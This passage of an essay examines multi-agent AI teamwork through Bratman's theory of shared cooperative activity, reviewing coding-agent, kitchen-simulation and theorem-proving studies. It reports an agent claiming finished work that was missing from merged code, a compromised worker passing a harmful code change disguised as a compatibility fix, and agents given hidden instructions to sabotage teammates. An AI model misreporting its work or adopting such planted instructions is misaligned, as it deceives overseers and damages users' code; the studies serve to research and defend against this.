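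The second agent was partly responsive. It extended its plan because of its partner's plan, apparently to make the merge work, but it had taken in only the name and position of the partner's option, not its default. The first agent also failed at uptake, because it didn't object when its partner's message gave the wrong default. Khatua and colleagues think that one message stating the exact default and asking the partner to copy it would have prevented the failure.

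The prompt may have encouraged this neglect of behaviour. Its coordination instructions covered files and line ranges but didn't ask the agents to compare defaults or outputs. The researchers had added instructions to address failures they saw in earlier runs, and they report that optimising the prompt brought only marginal improvement. But an agent that follows the prompt carefully will still talk mainly about line ranges. ParallACT's prompts did ask agents to share interfaces and assumptions, and messages still brought only small gains, so the wording is probably not the whole explanation.

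### What went wrong in 50 failed runs

Khatua and colleagues read the conversations and merged code of 50 failed runs to find out why coordination failed. They attributed 42% of the failures to expectation, 32% to commitment and 26% to communication. Fifty runs are too few to rank the causes reliably, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of expectation failures runs from about 29% to 56%. The examples are more informative than the percentages because they show different parts of the condition failing.

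In the communication example, one agent asked its partner, "Which approach would you prefer?", explaining that it wanted to resolve a conflict without losing any functionality. The partner received the question but neither answered it nor acted on it. The first agent therefore had no decision to take into account, and both agents continued with assumptions that might not fit together.

Agents can also waste a message channel through needless repetition, since a status report that a partner has already read gives the partner nothing new to respond to. A language model that checked the conversations for clear evidence of problems found needless repetition in 37% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations and unanswered or poorly answered questions in 21% of MiniMax-M2's. These figures are probably underestimates, because the checking model recorded at most one kind of problem per conversation and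 left out doubtful cases.

Expectation failures happen after an agent has made its plan clear. In one run, an agent announced it would insert a registry of filters into a file. Its partner planned to change the same file and said it would call the function `get_global_filters()` from the first agent's code. The researchers report that the partner then worked as if that code would not exist. It had understood enough of the plan to name the function, so it seems to have failed to revise its own plan.

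In another run, an agent more clearly failed to revise its plan. Its partner renamed the function `edit_file` to `edit_files` and made it handle several files. The agent wrote that it would continue "based on the current state I see", meaning the old function in its own copy, and kept writing code for a single file name. After the merge, the program passed a list of files to a command as if it were a single file name.

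An exchange that Stanford HAI quotes is harder to classify. One agent warned its partner that there would be a merge conflict if the partner also added the first agent's `guid` type, a pattern that recognises a certain kind of identifier. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that type. The article describes this as disregarding the warning, and says that people would find it insulting if a colleague overwrote their code. But the partner clearly knew what the first agent was building, and may have copied it in a clumsy attempt to make the section complete. It did not take into account the first agent's plan to add the type itself. The merged code kept the partner's version, which lacked the curly braces that the pattern needed, and the tests failed.

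In the commitment example, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 that would run before anything else in the function `get()`. It later reported that the work was complete, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner had trusted the report and built on it. The partner did everything that responsiveness requires, but the plan it was responding to did not guide the other agent's work.

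A merge can lose lines that an agent did write, so one has to check the sender's own copy before counting such a case as a broken promise. The study's percentages also call for caution. GPT-5 sorted all the failed runs by visible symptom, and its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of 50 sampled runs. Duplicated work accounted for 33.2% of symptoms and incompatible designs for 29.7%, but broken commitments and unverifiable claims together made up only 8%, far below the 32% of failures that the researchers traced to commitment. The two counts are compatible, since a broken promise can show up as duplicated work or an incompatible design, but the gap shows how much the classification depends on interpretation.

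### Pairs that did adjust

Khatua and colleagues also describe a few successful runs in which the agents adjusted their plans to each other. The best evidence comes from a run in which two agents had to add classes called `IsHash` and `IsRegex` to dirty-equals, a Python library. One agent noticed that their plans might overlap and suggested checking the file and agreeing on a clean split of the work. The other offered two complete ways of dividing it, which differed in who would make the new classes available to the library's users. The first agent chose one and said which step it had already taken.

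This exchange shows all three parts of the condition. Each agent took in what the other had to build and settled the details of its own plan only after hearing from the other. Both options covered both features, so neither agent was bargaining to get its own feature built instead of the other's. An experimenter could strengthen this evidence by replaying the run with the other option chosen and checking whether the agent that made the offer then changes its part.

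Role division looks similar. In a run on Click, a library for building command-line programs, one agent said it would handle the code that launches a text editor and asked its partner to stay out of it. The partner agreed and said it would implement its own feature in a different layer of the program. The partner revised its plan, but the first agent gave an instruction without changing its own plan, so the exchange shows responsiveness in only one direction.

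In the example of resource division, one agent announced that it would modify lines 68 to 84 of a file. Its partner replied that it would not edit those lines and would insert its own function after line 84. Khatua and colleagues say that nothing in the prompt called for any of these behaviours. That is hard to accept here, because the prompt included an instruction to divide files into non-overlapping line ranges. The partner could also have replied this way if it treated the other agent merely as an obstacle to work around.

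The researchers found that these patterns were rare and largely absent from failed runs. They conclude that the models already have the underlying ability but do not use it reliably. The examples support the claim that some pairs of agents sometimes meet the condition.

### Is isolation to blame?

Programmers who work together can usually look at each other's code, but if one CooperBench agent reports that it has added a function at line 50, its partner can't check. Perhaps the failures come from this restriction and reveal little about the agents.

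Khatua and colleagues accept part of this explanation. They suggest that training makes language models cautious about claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent in a sealed container has to rely on claims it can't verify. It may look for the promised function in its own copy, not find it, and carry on as though its partner had written nothing. The researchers call this a "trust paradox" and offer it as a hypothesis about why agents fail to update their picture of a partner's work even after clear messages.

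In the conference version, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with about three out of ten for agents. Isolation therefore doesn't make the tasks unmanageable. It could still contribute to the agents' failures if they depend more than people do on seeing the code, but then the failures would also reveal a weakness in the agents. People acting together often respond to plans they can't inspect, as when a traveller takes a friend's word that she has booked the morning flight.

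Even so, a single design can't separate the effect of isolation from the effect of poor responsiveness. It helps to look at teams whose members can see each other's files, and at harnesses that let an agent check what its partner has told it.

### AECP: when the harness checks what agents tell each other

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, tested a harness of this kind. Under their Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol, agents must write structured records, which the harness connects to the code, instead of sending each other free-form messages. The agents build a whole program from a written description. A leader plans the modules and assigns them to three workers, who write them in parallel in one shared workspace. Unlike the pairs in CooperBench, these teams have a leader and an assigned joint aim.

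Workers use one type of record for findings, such as the fact that a function returns nothing if a user doesn't exist. The harness shows the finding to other workers when they open the relevant code. The other type is a contract, which declares how the rest of the program can use a module. When a worker submits the module, the harness compares the code with the contract, without running the code, and rejects the submission if it finds a definite mismatch. The worker must then fix the code or revise the contract. If a contract changes, workers whose modules depend on the changed part can't finish until they have read the new version.

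These rules support different parts of the condition. Showing workers a finding when they need it and making them read a revised contract both make uptake more likely. Checking submissions addresses commitment failures, because a worker can't just claim to have built what it promised. But Xue and colleagues leave it to the workers to adapt their code to a revised contract, rather than having the harness rewrite their plans.

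The researchers ran five models on three benchmarks and scored each program by the proportion of hidden tests it passed. A single agent averaged 0.471 and a team using AECP averaged 0.521, a relative improvement of 10.6%. The AECP team's average was 28.2% higher than that of an otherwise identical team using free-form messages, which implies that the free-form team averaged about 0.41. AECP teams used 46% more tokens than a single agent, and when the researchers separated tasks by difficulty, a single agent did best on the easy ones.

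In the team with free-form messages, workers shared a workspace and could see each other's files, yet on average they did worse than one agent. A team of isolated workers who handed their code to a central manager for merging scored about 0.48, slightly better than one agent. Workers in a shared workspace can disturb each other's unfinished code, but these results still make it hard to blame poor teamwork on isolation alone.

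The comparison between the two protocols can't show which rule improved the scores, because AECP changes several things at once. For example, besides delivering findings and checking contracts, it creates placeholder modules so that workers can start using a partner's code before the partner has written it.

Some of the details bear on the trust paradox. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, the harness delivered about 42 findings per task, and a language model judged that recipients used 36% of them in their later work. A worker could attach a small test to a finding, which the harness ran before passing the finding on with a label. Findings that had passed such a test made up 71% of deliveries but 88% of the findings used. Recipients therefore used

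0.36 × 0.88 / 0.71 ≈ 45%

of the checked findings, but only

0.36 × 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 15%

of the unchecked ones. This is what we would expect if agents discount claims they can't verify. It could also be that the findings which are easy to test are the more useful ones, and an unused finding may simply have required no change.

Agents sometimes failed to keep even the commitments they had written down. In the same runs, the harness rejected 16% of submissions because the code did not match the worker's own contract. In CooperBench, a partner would have discovered such a mismatch only after the merge, if at all.

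More trust would not always help. In 20 test cases, Xue and colleagues had one worker pass on a harmful code change that looked like a compatibility requirement. With free-form messages, the instruction reached another worker in 19 cases, and a worker adopted it in eight. The workers who adopted it revised their code at a partner's request, apparently for the sake of the joint program, so their responsiveness made the team easier to sabotage. No instruction got through under AECP, because the compromised worker tried to send it as a message and the protocol has no messages. The researchers did not test harmful instructions hidden in the records.

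It is also unclear how much of AECP's success to credit to the agents. A rule that makes workers read a revised contract, like a harness that locks files, would work just as well on a worker that doesn't care about the joint result. The evidence for responsiveness is what a worker does after reading, such as whether it rewrites a function that depended on the old contract even if the harness would let it finish without the change.

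### Newer scores

The CooperBench results in the table above come from 2025 models. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 47 of the benchmark's tasks. A single agent solved 26 of them and an ordinary pair solved 13. This 50% drop is slightly larger than the drops for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A pair using the researchers' own system, Relic, solved 28. In Relic, agents that repeatedly run into the same problem can propose a rule, such as that someone must review every change to an interface before the team merges it. If the team approves that rule, the harness assigns the reviews and checks for evidence that they took place. The difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that the pair was better than one agent. But the model was the same when a pair solved only 13, so the harness can make a large difference to a pair's performance.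 Relic's software also helps choose each agent's next action, so some of the adjustment to the partner happens outside the model.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues separated the effect of reading rules from the effect of having the harness enforce them. They gave new agents, with no memory of earlier work, the rules that previous teams had developed. The new agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read them as text, and 41.2% when the harness also enforced them. Agents can evidently improve their work by reading rules that others wrote, but enforcement improved it further.

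On the full benchmark, Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. Relic solved 371 of the other 469, or 79.1%. The best previously released result for two equal partners with a shared git server was 59.1%, and a team with a leader reached 74.4%. These systems may have used different models, so the comparison on 47 tasks is more reliable. The exclusions suggest that the original scores were too low. If no agent could have passed the broken tasks, GPT-5's results on the rest would be 67% for one agent and 39% for a pair, with the ratio between them unchanged.

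Teams sometimes do better than single agents. In *TeamBench* (2026), where agents take separate roles in the same task, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 37.8% as a team and 35.6% alone. Several models that were weaker alone improved much more, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4 points. In CooperBench, most pairs of features conflict by design, so two agents that don't revise their plans are unlikely to succeed by luck.

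## Mutual responsiveness in action: adjusting to a partner and helping it

Mutual responsiveness in action means that each party adjusts what it is doing to what the other is doing, so as to further the joint activity. Two singers who have agreed on every detail of a duet still have to listen to each other while they sing. If one comes in late, the other can hold a note until the first catches up, without either of them changing the plan.

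An experimenter can test for mutual responsiveness in action by keeping the partner's plan the same and varying how the partner carries it out. The coding agents in sealed containers had little opportunity to pass such a test, but several studies from 2026 put agents in a simulated kitchen, where they can see each other work.

### Prepackaged cooperation and the unhelpful singers

Bratman's 1992 paper has two cases that help define mutual responsiveness in action. In one, which he calls prepackaged cooperation, two people plan their joint activity thoroughly in advance, and then each does their part without further contact. They responded to each other while planning, and their subplans mesh. But neither adjusts to the other while acting, so Bratman does not count this as shared cooperative activity. They may still share an intention, since they can have all the required attitudes before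 either acts.

In the other case, two people sing a duet, and each fits their notes to the other's and expects the other to sing well. If either stumbled, the other would not help and would be glad to see their partner fail. Both are good singers, so neither stumbles and the performance succeeds. Bratman says that they sing the duet together intentionally, but that this too falls short of shared cooperative activity, because they have responsiveness in action but lack mutual support.

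Hoffman treats mutual support as a special case of responsiveness, in which someone acts solely to support what the other intends. It needs a separate test because a recording of the singers' duet would sound the same as one by two singers willing to help each other. The two pairs differ in what they would do if something went wrong.

Many agent teams resemble the people in the prepackaged case. Two coding agents that agree who will edit which function, and then work on separate copies until the merge, are doing almost exactly what Bratman describes. Subagents that carry out a main agent's orders and return their results are further from cooperation, because they usually don't take part in the planning either. A team whose members work separately can still have a joint aim, as Ludwig's saboteurs do even though they must not contact one another during their mission.

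It is harder to say which teams resemble the unhelpful singers. A coding agent that doesn't answer its partner's question behaves somewhat like them, but it may only have failed to take in the question. And if no agent in a team needs help, we can't tell from the team's log whether the others would have given it.

### A kitchen in which agents can watch each other

In the video game Overcooked, a team of cooks prepares and serves dishes against the clock. Researchers use a simplified version, Overcooked-AI, which Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2019. The kitchen is a grid with ingredients, chopping boards, pots and a serving counter. Each cook can carry one object at a time, and the cooks share one score.

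A dish takes several steps that depend on each other. To make onion and tomato soup, for example, the cooks have to slice both vegetables, put the slices in a pot, cook the soup and serve it. If both cooks fetch onions, the pot will have no tomatoes. Some layouts put a counter between the cooks, so neither can finish a dish alone.

In these experiments, the language model usually chooses a short task, such as fetching a tomato, and ordinary software finds the route and carries it out. How quickly an agent can respond to its partner therefore depends partly on when the harness next prompts the model for a decision. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models chose every movement themselves, they often failed at tasks that a single cook can do alone.

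### Inferring what the partner is doing

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent does when its partner switches to a different task. In this version of the game, two cooks make burritos from a tortilla, boiled rice, and either steak or mushrooms. A language model controls one cook, and a neural network controls the other. The researchers trained 12 of these partner networks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, and gave them different preferences. Some tend to wash plates, for example, while others avoid it.

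The partner never announces its task, so the agent has to infer it from the partner's movements. The researchers' system, BayesBeliefAgent, does this with Bayes' rule:

P(task | moves) ∝ P(task) × P(move₁ | task) × P(move₂ | task) × …

The starting probability, P(task), depends on how often the partner seems to have done each task so far. The system estimates how likely a move is by using the software that controls its own cook, assuming that the partner would do the task similarly.

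Suppose the system assigns equal probability to its partner washing plates and cooking rice. The partner then takes a step towards the sink, which a cook washing plates would take 60% of the time and a cook making rice 10% of the time. The probability that the partner is washing plates rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. A second such step raises it to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.01), or about 97%.

BayesBeliefAgent also uses these calculations to decide when to interrupt its current task. If it was confident that the partner was washing plates but the partner then heads for the rice, those moves are very unlikely under its earlier estimate, so the software stops the task and prompts the language model to choose again. To avoid reacting to a single odd step, it does this only if the earlier estimate had a probability of at least 65% and had stayed the same for three updates. It also waits at least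 six steps between interruptions.

### The belief-action gap

An agent may correctly infer that its partner is washing plates and still go on washing plates itself. Goel and colleagues call this the belief-action gap. They take the decision points at which an agent has correctly identified its partner's task, and calculate the share at which it chooses or continues a task that doesn't complement the partner's:

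gap rate = (decisions with a correct estimate and a non-complementary task) / (decisions with a correct estimate).

If an agent is right about its partner at 50 decision points but fails to complement the partner's work at ten of them, its gap rate is 0.20.

The researchers compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, an earlier system that also uses a language model to plan. ProAgent predicts what its partner intends but doesn't interrupt its own task when the partner changes course. The table gives averages over the three groups of partners. "Quick adjustment" means that the agent chose a complementary task within three steps after its partner's actions contradicted the earlier estimate.

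| Kitchen | System | Accuracy about partner's task | Gap rate | Quick adjustment | Same task as partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Open | ProAgent | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Ring-shaped | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Ring-shaped | ProAgent | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Forced coordination | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
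| Forced coordination | ProAgent | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

In the open kitchen, the two systems judged their partners almost equally well, with accuracies of 0.79 and 0.78. But ProAgent's gap rate was 0.41, about twice BayesBeliefAgent's 0.20. Testing only whether the agents knew what their partners were doing would have shown almost no difference between them. Responsiveness in action also requires the agent to act on that knowledge, since even the Stranger on Fifth Avenue may know exactly where the two friends are walking.

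It is less clear what this result shows about language models. ProAgent's harness prompts the model for a new task only when the current one is finished, has become impossible or has taken too long. If the partner changes course before then, the model cannot respond. In BayesBeliefAgent, ordinary code detects the change and interrupts the task, and the model only chooses what to do next. Much of the difference in responsiveness therefore comes from the harness.

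Other experiments in the study support this reading. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent earned an average reward of 1,533 and interrupted itself about twice per game. A version that prompted the model for a new task every ten steps earned 1,490 with 43 interruptions, and one in which a second language model decided when to interrupt earned 1,480 with 119. The model therefore did about as well when the harness prompted it often enough, although the study does not report gap rates for these versions.

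Goel and colleagues also tested the two uses of the estimate separately. With the same partners, the average reward was 1,190 when the system gave the model its estimate of what the partner was doing but never interrupted a task, and 1,405 when it interrupted tasks but didn't pass on its estimate. The rewards varied widely from game to game, so this comparison alone is not decisive. But adding interruptions to a system that already passed on its estimate significantly reduced the gap in five of the seven settings the researchers analysed.

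It is unclear which system BayesBeliefAgent was compared with. It is ProAgent in the main results, but an appendix attributes the same figures to BayesBeliefAgent with interruptions switched off, and the differences in gap rate match that version exactly. If the appendix is right, both systems had the same information about the partner and differed only in whether they could interrupt a task, which would be a cleaner test. If the other system was ProAgent, the prompts also differed, because BayesBeliefAgent's prompt suggested tasks that would complement the partner's.

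The gap rate also depends on a fixed list of which tasks complement each other. On that list, serving a finished burrito complements a partner who is assembling one, but not a partner who is cooking rice. So an agent raises its gap rate when it sensibly delivers a burrito while its partner starts the rice for the next one. Both systems were scored with the same list, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

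The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Replacing it with GPT-5.2 left BayesBeliefAgent's average gap rate in the open kitchen almost unchanged, at 0.21. The researchers don't report ProAgent's gap rate with GPT-5.2, and both language models are well behind those of late 2026. The researchers also measured how the language-model agent adjusted to its partner but not whether the partner adjusted to it, so even a gap rate of zero would not have shown mutual responsiveness.

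### A team with one unreliable cook

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested how teams respond when one member's behaviour gets in the way. They put four agents, all using GPT-5.4 mini, in a kitchen to make onion and tomato soup. Players 1 and 2 fetch the onions and tomatoes, Player 3 slices them and fills the pots, and Player 4 cooks and serves. The agents can see one another's actions and send messages while they work. An episode lasts 180 seconds, and the team's score is the number of soups it serves.

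In three quarters of the 720 episodes, Player 2 had hidden instructions to misbehave in one of three ways. As the "Reneger", it promised to do its job and then did someone else's. As the "Misallocator", it did its own job but also kept taking over other players' work. As the "Disruptor", it kept its promises and stayed in its role, but put ingredients in inconvenient places. In each case, about 30% of its relevant actions broke the rules of good teamwork.

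The table shows results for teams with the standard instructions. "First noticed" is the average action number, out of a possible 250, at which a teammate first stated the problem.

| Player 2's behaviour | Soups served | First noticed | Episodes in which a teammate named Player 2 | Episodes in which a message also described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
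| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

In 88% to 97% of episodes, at least one teammate eventually directed a correction at Player 2. These rates don't necessarily show reliable detection, because the agents' instructions required them to address a particular player by name whenever they raised a problem. With only three teammates to choose from, an agent could easily name Player 2 at some point without having worked out who was at fault. The researchers coded messages only from episodes with an unreliable member, so we don't know how often teammates corrected a cooperative Player 2.

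A message that describes a problem is better evidence that an agent has understood it than a repeated request is. With the Disruptor, agents often repeated requests, such as asking Player 2 to bring the tomato slice to the board, without adding new information. The missing slice was easy to see, but its cause was an action several steps earlier. With the Reneger, a teammate could compare a promise with what Player 2 did next. Broken promises between coding agents were harder to catch because the partner couldn't see what the other agent had done.

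Heo and colleagues measured recovery by how much faster a team served soups after someone noticed the problem. Teams recovered most clearly from the Reneger, less reliably from the Misallocator, and hardly at all from the Disruptor. Teams named the Disruptor most often but described its effects least often, so the researchers conclude that teams recover when one message both names the responsible player and describes what is wrong. They suggest that a busy kitchen leaves no time for a second message to clarify the first.

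That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The three kinds of misbehaviour differ in other ways, and the Disruptor's may be harder to repair, since someone has to find each misplaced ingredient and carry it back. The Reneger reduced the number of soups significantly in only one of the three kitchens, so teams had less to recover from. Within each condition, episodes in which a message both named Player 2 and described the problem ended with only slightly more soups than episodes in which someone named Player 2, for example 6.4 compared with 5.9 for the Reneger. A kitchen also needs time to produce its first soup, so serving would probably speed up after an early detection anyway.

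### Helping, replacing and interfering

In 48.3% of corrections in the Reneger episodes, the speaker said it would change its own task instead of telling Player 2 what to do. This was the highest rate in any condition, and Heo and colleagues think it explains much of the recovery. In one such correction, a teammate told Player 2 that the tomatoes were already in the pot and said it would go and serve. The figure doesn't show how often agents then did what they said they would.

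Mutual support is a readiness to help the other do its part. An agent that covers for an unreliable cook does the cook's part itself, so it isn't giving the help that Bratman's singers would refuse each other, although the two look alike. Similarly, if a singer forgets the words, her partner may save the duet by singing the next line for her, but whispering it to her would also help her do her part.

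Heo and colleagues' software prevented messages from changing Player 2's actions, so the other agents couldn't help it with the equivalent of a whispered prompt. They could keep making soup only by working around it. They may have been ready to help a partner that was trying to do its job, but these episodes didn't include one. A better test would have used a partner whose path to the chopping board was blocked, or that didn't know where the tomatoes were.

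The agents' instructions also explain some of the times they covered for each other. Each agent had instructions to take over another role if that role had been idle for a long time and was holding up the soup, and to consider stepping in after repeating a correction. An agent that covered for another may have been following a rule, so its behaviour is weak evidence of a wider readiness to help.

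A simpler explanation is that the agents were pursuing the score. All four benefit from every soup, so an agent that cared nothing about its partners' contributions would still have reason to do a job that nobody else was doing. The unhelpful singers differ because each would rather see the other fail than help the duet succeed. An agent that acted on such a preference would lower its own score, because the score is shared.

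However, an agent that helps its partner because it wants the joint result can still be giving mutual support. A cook who intends that the team make soup through everyone's contributions has the same reason to help a struggling partner as Bratman's traveller has to help with the luggage. Hoffman's description of support as action taken solely to help the partner therefore seems too strict, since someone who whispers a forgotten line to a singing partner may well do it for the sake of the duet.

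The key question is whether the agent's plan includes the partner's contribution. An agent that wants only soup should help a struggling partner or take over its work, whichever is faster. An agent that intends to succeed partly through its partner should sometimes choose to help even when taking over would be equally fast. In Heo and colleagues' kitchen, covering for Player 2 is consistent with either intention. Bratman requires a readiness to help in only some circumstances, so an agent that takes over when there is no time to explain could still meet his condition.

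The Misallocator shows that taking over a partner's work can also hinder the partner. It was instructed to tell teammates who complained that it was only helping to keep things moving. It did useful tasks and didn't hide ingredients, but teams with a Misallocator served 6.3 soups on average, compared with 7.4 for cooperative teams. Player 4 gets the soup made sooner by filling a pot when Player 3 is stuck, but if Player 2 fills it while Player 3 is on the way with the ingredients, Player 3 has wasted a trip. An observer therefore has to know whether the partner needed help to tell whether the action was support.

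### The cost of watching each other too closely

Heo and colleagues also gave some teams stricter instructions. When progress was clearly falling short, agents had to name the player responsible, describe the problem and give a specific order to correct it. This raised the average from 2.7 to 4.8 soups with the Disruptor and from 5.0 to 6.5 with the Misallocator, but hardly changed it with the Reneger.

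But in teams where everyone was cooperative, the same instructions reduced the average from 8.0 to 5.0 soups. According to the researchers, agents began to blame teammates for ordinary delays. Each complaint interrupted both the sender and the recipient, although many of the delays would have ended on their own.

The loss is better established than the benefit. These comparisons use 30 pairs of episodes for each condition, and their averages under the standard instructions differ from those for the larger set of 90 episodes in the table. In the larger set, teams with the Disruptor averaged 4.7 soups, almost the same as the 4.8 that teams made under the stricter instructions. Cooperative teams in that set averaged 7.4, so the stricter instructions would still have reduced their output by about a third.

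Constant adjustment is therefore a poor sign of cooperation. Bratman requires responsiveness to track the joint activity, and a cook who stops to criticise every short delay responds closely to the others but causes less soup to be made. BayesBeliefAgent's results also suggest this, since it did as well with two interruptions per game as other versions did with dozens. A cooperative agent should respond when a partner's action affects the dish and otherwise carry on with its own work.

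### Partners that adjust back

In these experiments, the misbehaving cook ignored corrections, and Goel and colleagues' partners had fixed preferences. When both parties adjust, they can get in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Biswas and colleagues studied this problem in a kitchen where two cooks must choose the same salad without exchanging messages. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side, so a cook that chooses a different recipe from its partner makes no progress.

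GPT-6.1 Sol was tested in a version of ProAgent's harness. Each pair of cooks played five short episodes in a row, and before each one the model received a summary of the earlier ones. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded every time with partners that always made the same salad, so it must have fitted its own choice to theirs.

GPT-6.1 succeeded in 89% of episodes with partners that could make any of three salads and had learned to follow another cook's choice. This doesn't establish that the model was responsive, because the partner may have done all the adjusting by following whichever recipe GPT-6.1 chose. An observer would have to check whether the model ever changed its choice because of which items the partner had picked up.

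The most demanding partners could make only two of six salads, and GPT-6.1 didn't know which two. It succeeded in 33% of these episodes. The partners were split equally among three types with no salads in common, so a cook that always made the same salad would have chosen one that a third of them could make. GPT-6.1 did learn something from experience, as its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

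Agents trained with NestRL, the researchers' own method, succeeded in 82% of episodes with the partners that could make every salad and 77% with the limited ones. These agents are small neural networks, not language models. The researchers first trained a set of agents with partners that always made the same salad, and these agents learned to wait and see what the other cook was making. They then trained new agents with these agents as partners. Nothing happens if both cooks wait, so the new agents learned to act first.

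When their partners could make every salad, the NestRL agents committed to a recipe first in about 80% of episodes, and the partner usually followed. When partners had limited abilities, the agents often picked up one ingredient and held it while they watched the partner. If the partner could use that ingredient, it typically fetched the matching one after 12 steps. If it couldn't, it typically fetched some other ingredient after 29 steps. In 61% of the episodes where the agents guessed wrong, they switched to something the partner could make. They succeeded in only 21% of the episodes where they switched, and in none where they didn't.

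Taking the lead can therefore be a form of responsiveness. For example, an agent might hold up an onion to see whether its partner will fetch lettuce, then use the partner's response to decide what to do next. In a study with 25 people, participants rated a NestRL agent as more adaptive than a competing agent. Teams with the NestRL agent delivered the salad in 80% of episodes, compared with 52% for teams with the competing agent.

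GPT-6.1 may also be able to probe a partner in this way, but the harness made this difficult. As in Goel and colleagues' version of ProAgent, the model could choose a new task only after the last one had ended or failed. It had a command to wait for a few steps, but it could not change course mid-task if its partner reached for the wrong vegetable. Its improvement between episodes shows that it could use a partner's past actions to plan better, which is closer to responsiveness in intention than to the adjustments two singers make mid-song.

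## Coordination through a shared record: large agent teams

A team of a thousand agents contains 499,500 pairs, and no agent can follow what all the others are doing. Large teams therefore tend to coordinate through a shared record, such as a database, a task graph or a set of files that every agent reads and writes. Some of the strongest results from agent teams come from teams that work this way. A shared record can also make separate pieces of work fit together so reliably that it is unclear whether the agents need to intend the fit.

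### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. A team of dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. The leader of a human project with the same goal congratulated Anthropic on finishing first in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026).

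According to Anthropic, the agents' first attempts had some early success, but the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of which results depended on which, and duplicated work. These attempts contributed only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

The team succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform researchers at Columbia University had designed for this kind of work. Its central record is a graph that links each theorem statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on. The agents used the graph to decide what to prove next and searched plain-language descriptions of the statements for results they could reuse. The finished proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. People wrote none of the mathematics, though a researcher occasionally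 set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

The switch was not a controlled experiment. Prove2Me also reduced the time Lean needed to check each proof, so some of the improvement may have come from faster checking.

### Why separately written proofs fit together

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain the platform's method with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. In any set of more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one corner has √n or more neighbours in the set. On an ordinary cube, for instance, any five of the eight corners include one that shares edges with at least two of the other four.

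Huang's proof combines three main lemmas. If T is the theorem and L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the lemmas, the work goes as follows:

1. One agent writes a proof of T that uses the three lemmas as if someone had already proved them. Lean checks this proof, which establishes (L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ L₃) → T.
2. Each lemma that still lacks a proof is now an open problem on the platform. Nobody can edit its statement.
3. Other agents prove the lemmas in any order and by any method. The platform accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the listed statement, without gaps or new assumptions.
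4. Once L₁, L₂ and L₃ all have proofs, T follows, and the platform marks it as proved.

The agent in step 1 relied only on each lemma's statement, so it doesn't matter how another agent proves the lemma. The ban on editing also matters, because if someone could change L₂ after step 1, the agent proving L₂ and the agent relying on it might be working with different statements.

Software rarely has descriptions this complete. In the example of the shop with stale prices, the two programmers' changes merged cleanly, but one change relied on every price change going through the update function, which the function's name and inputs didn't indicate. A theorem's statement contains everything that another proof may rely on, so two agents can't disagree about it in the same way.

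The guarantee is conditional, so if L₂ is false, the proof in step 1 is still correct but can't lead to a proof of T. Local checks could also miss a circle in which the proof of T relies on L₁ and the proof of L₁ relies on T. Each proof would pass its own check, but together they would prove neither T nor L₁. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project, which would have exposed a circle.

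### A substitute for shared intention, or a shared calendar?

The graph makes the agents' plans mesh, meaning that the plans can succeed together. Bratman's condition requires the agents to intend this mesh, so the mesh alone doesn't show whether they met the condition.

The graph may be a substitute for shared intention. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can prove a lemma without downloading the theorem that depends on it. Such an agent need not know that anyone is trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. It need not be trying to help, either, because Prove2Me gives contributors credit for closing open theorems and for proposing statements that other proofs later import. An agent that wanted only credit would have reason to produce lemmas that others can use. It would resemble the painter whose red paint happens to match that of a painter working for someone else, except that the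 graph removes the luck.

The graph may instead be a means by which the agents carry out an intention to make their plans mesh. Two parents may enter their work shifts in a shared calendar so that one of them is always free to collect their child from school. With the calendar, they don't have to discuss this every morning, but they still intend their plans to fit together, and they keep the calendar for that reason. Bratman's third condition specifies what the parties intend but not the means they use.

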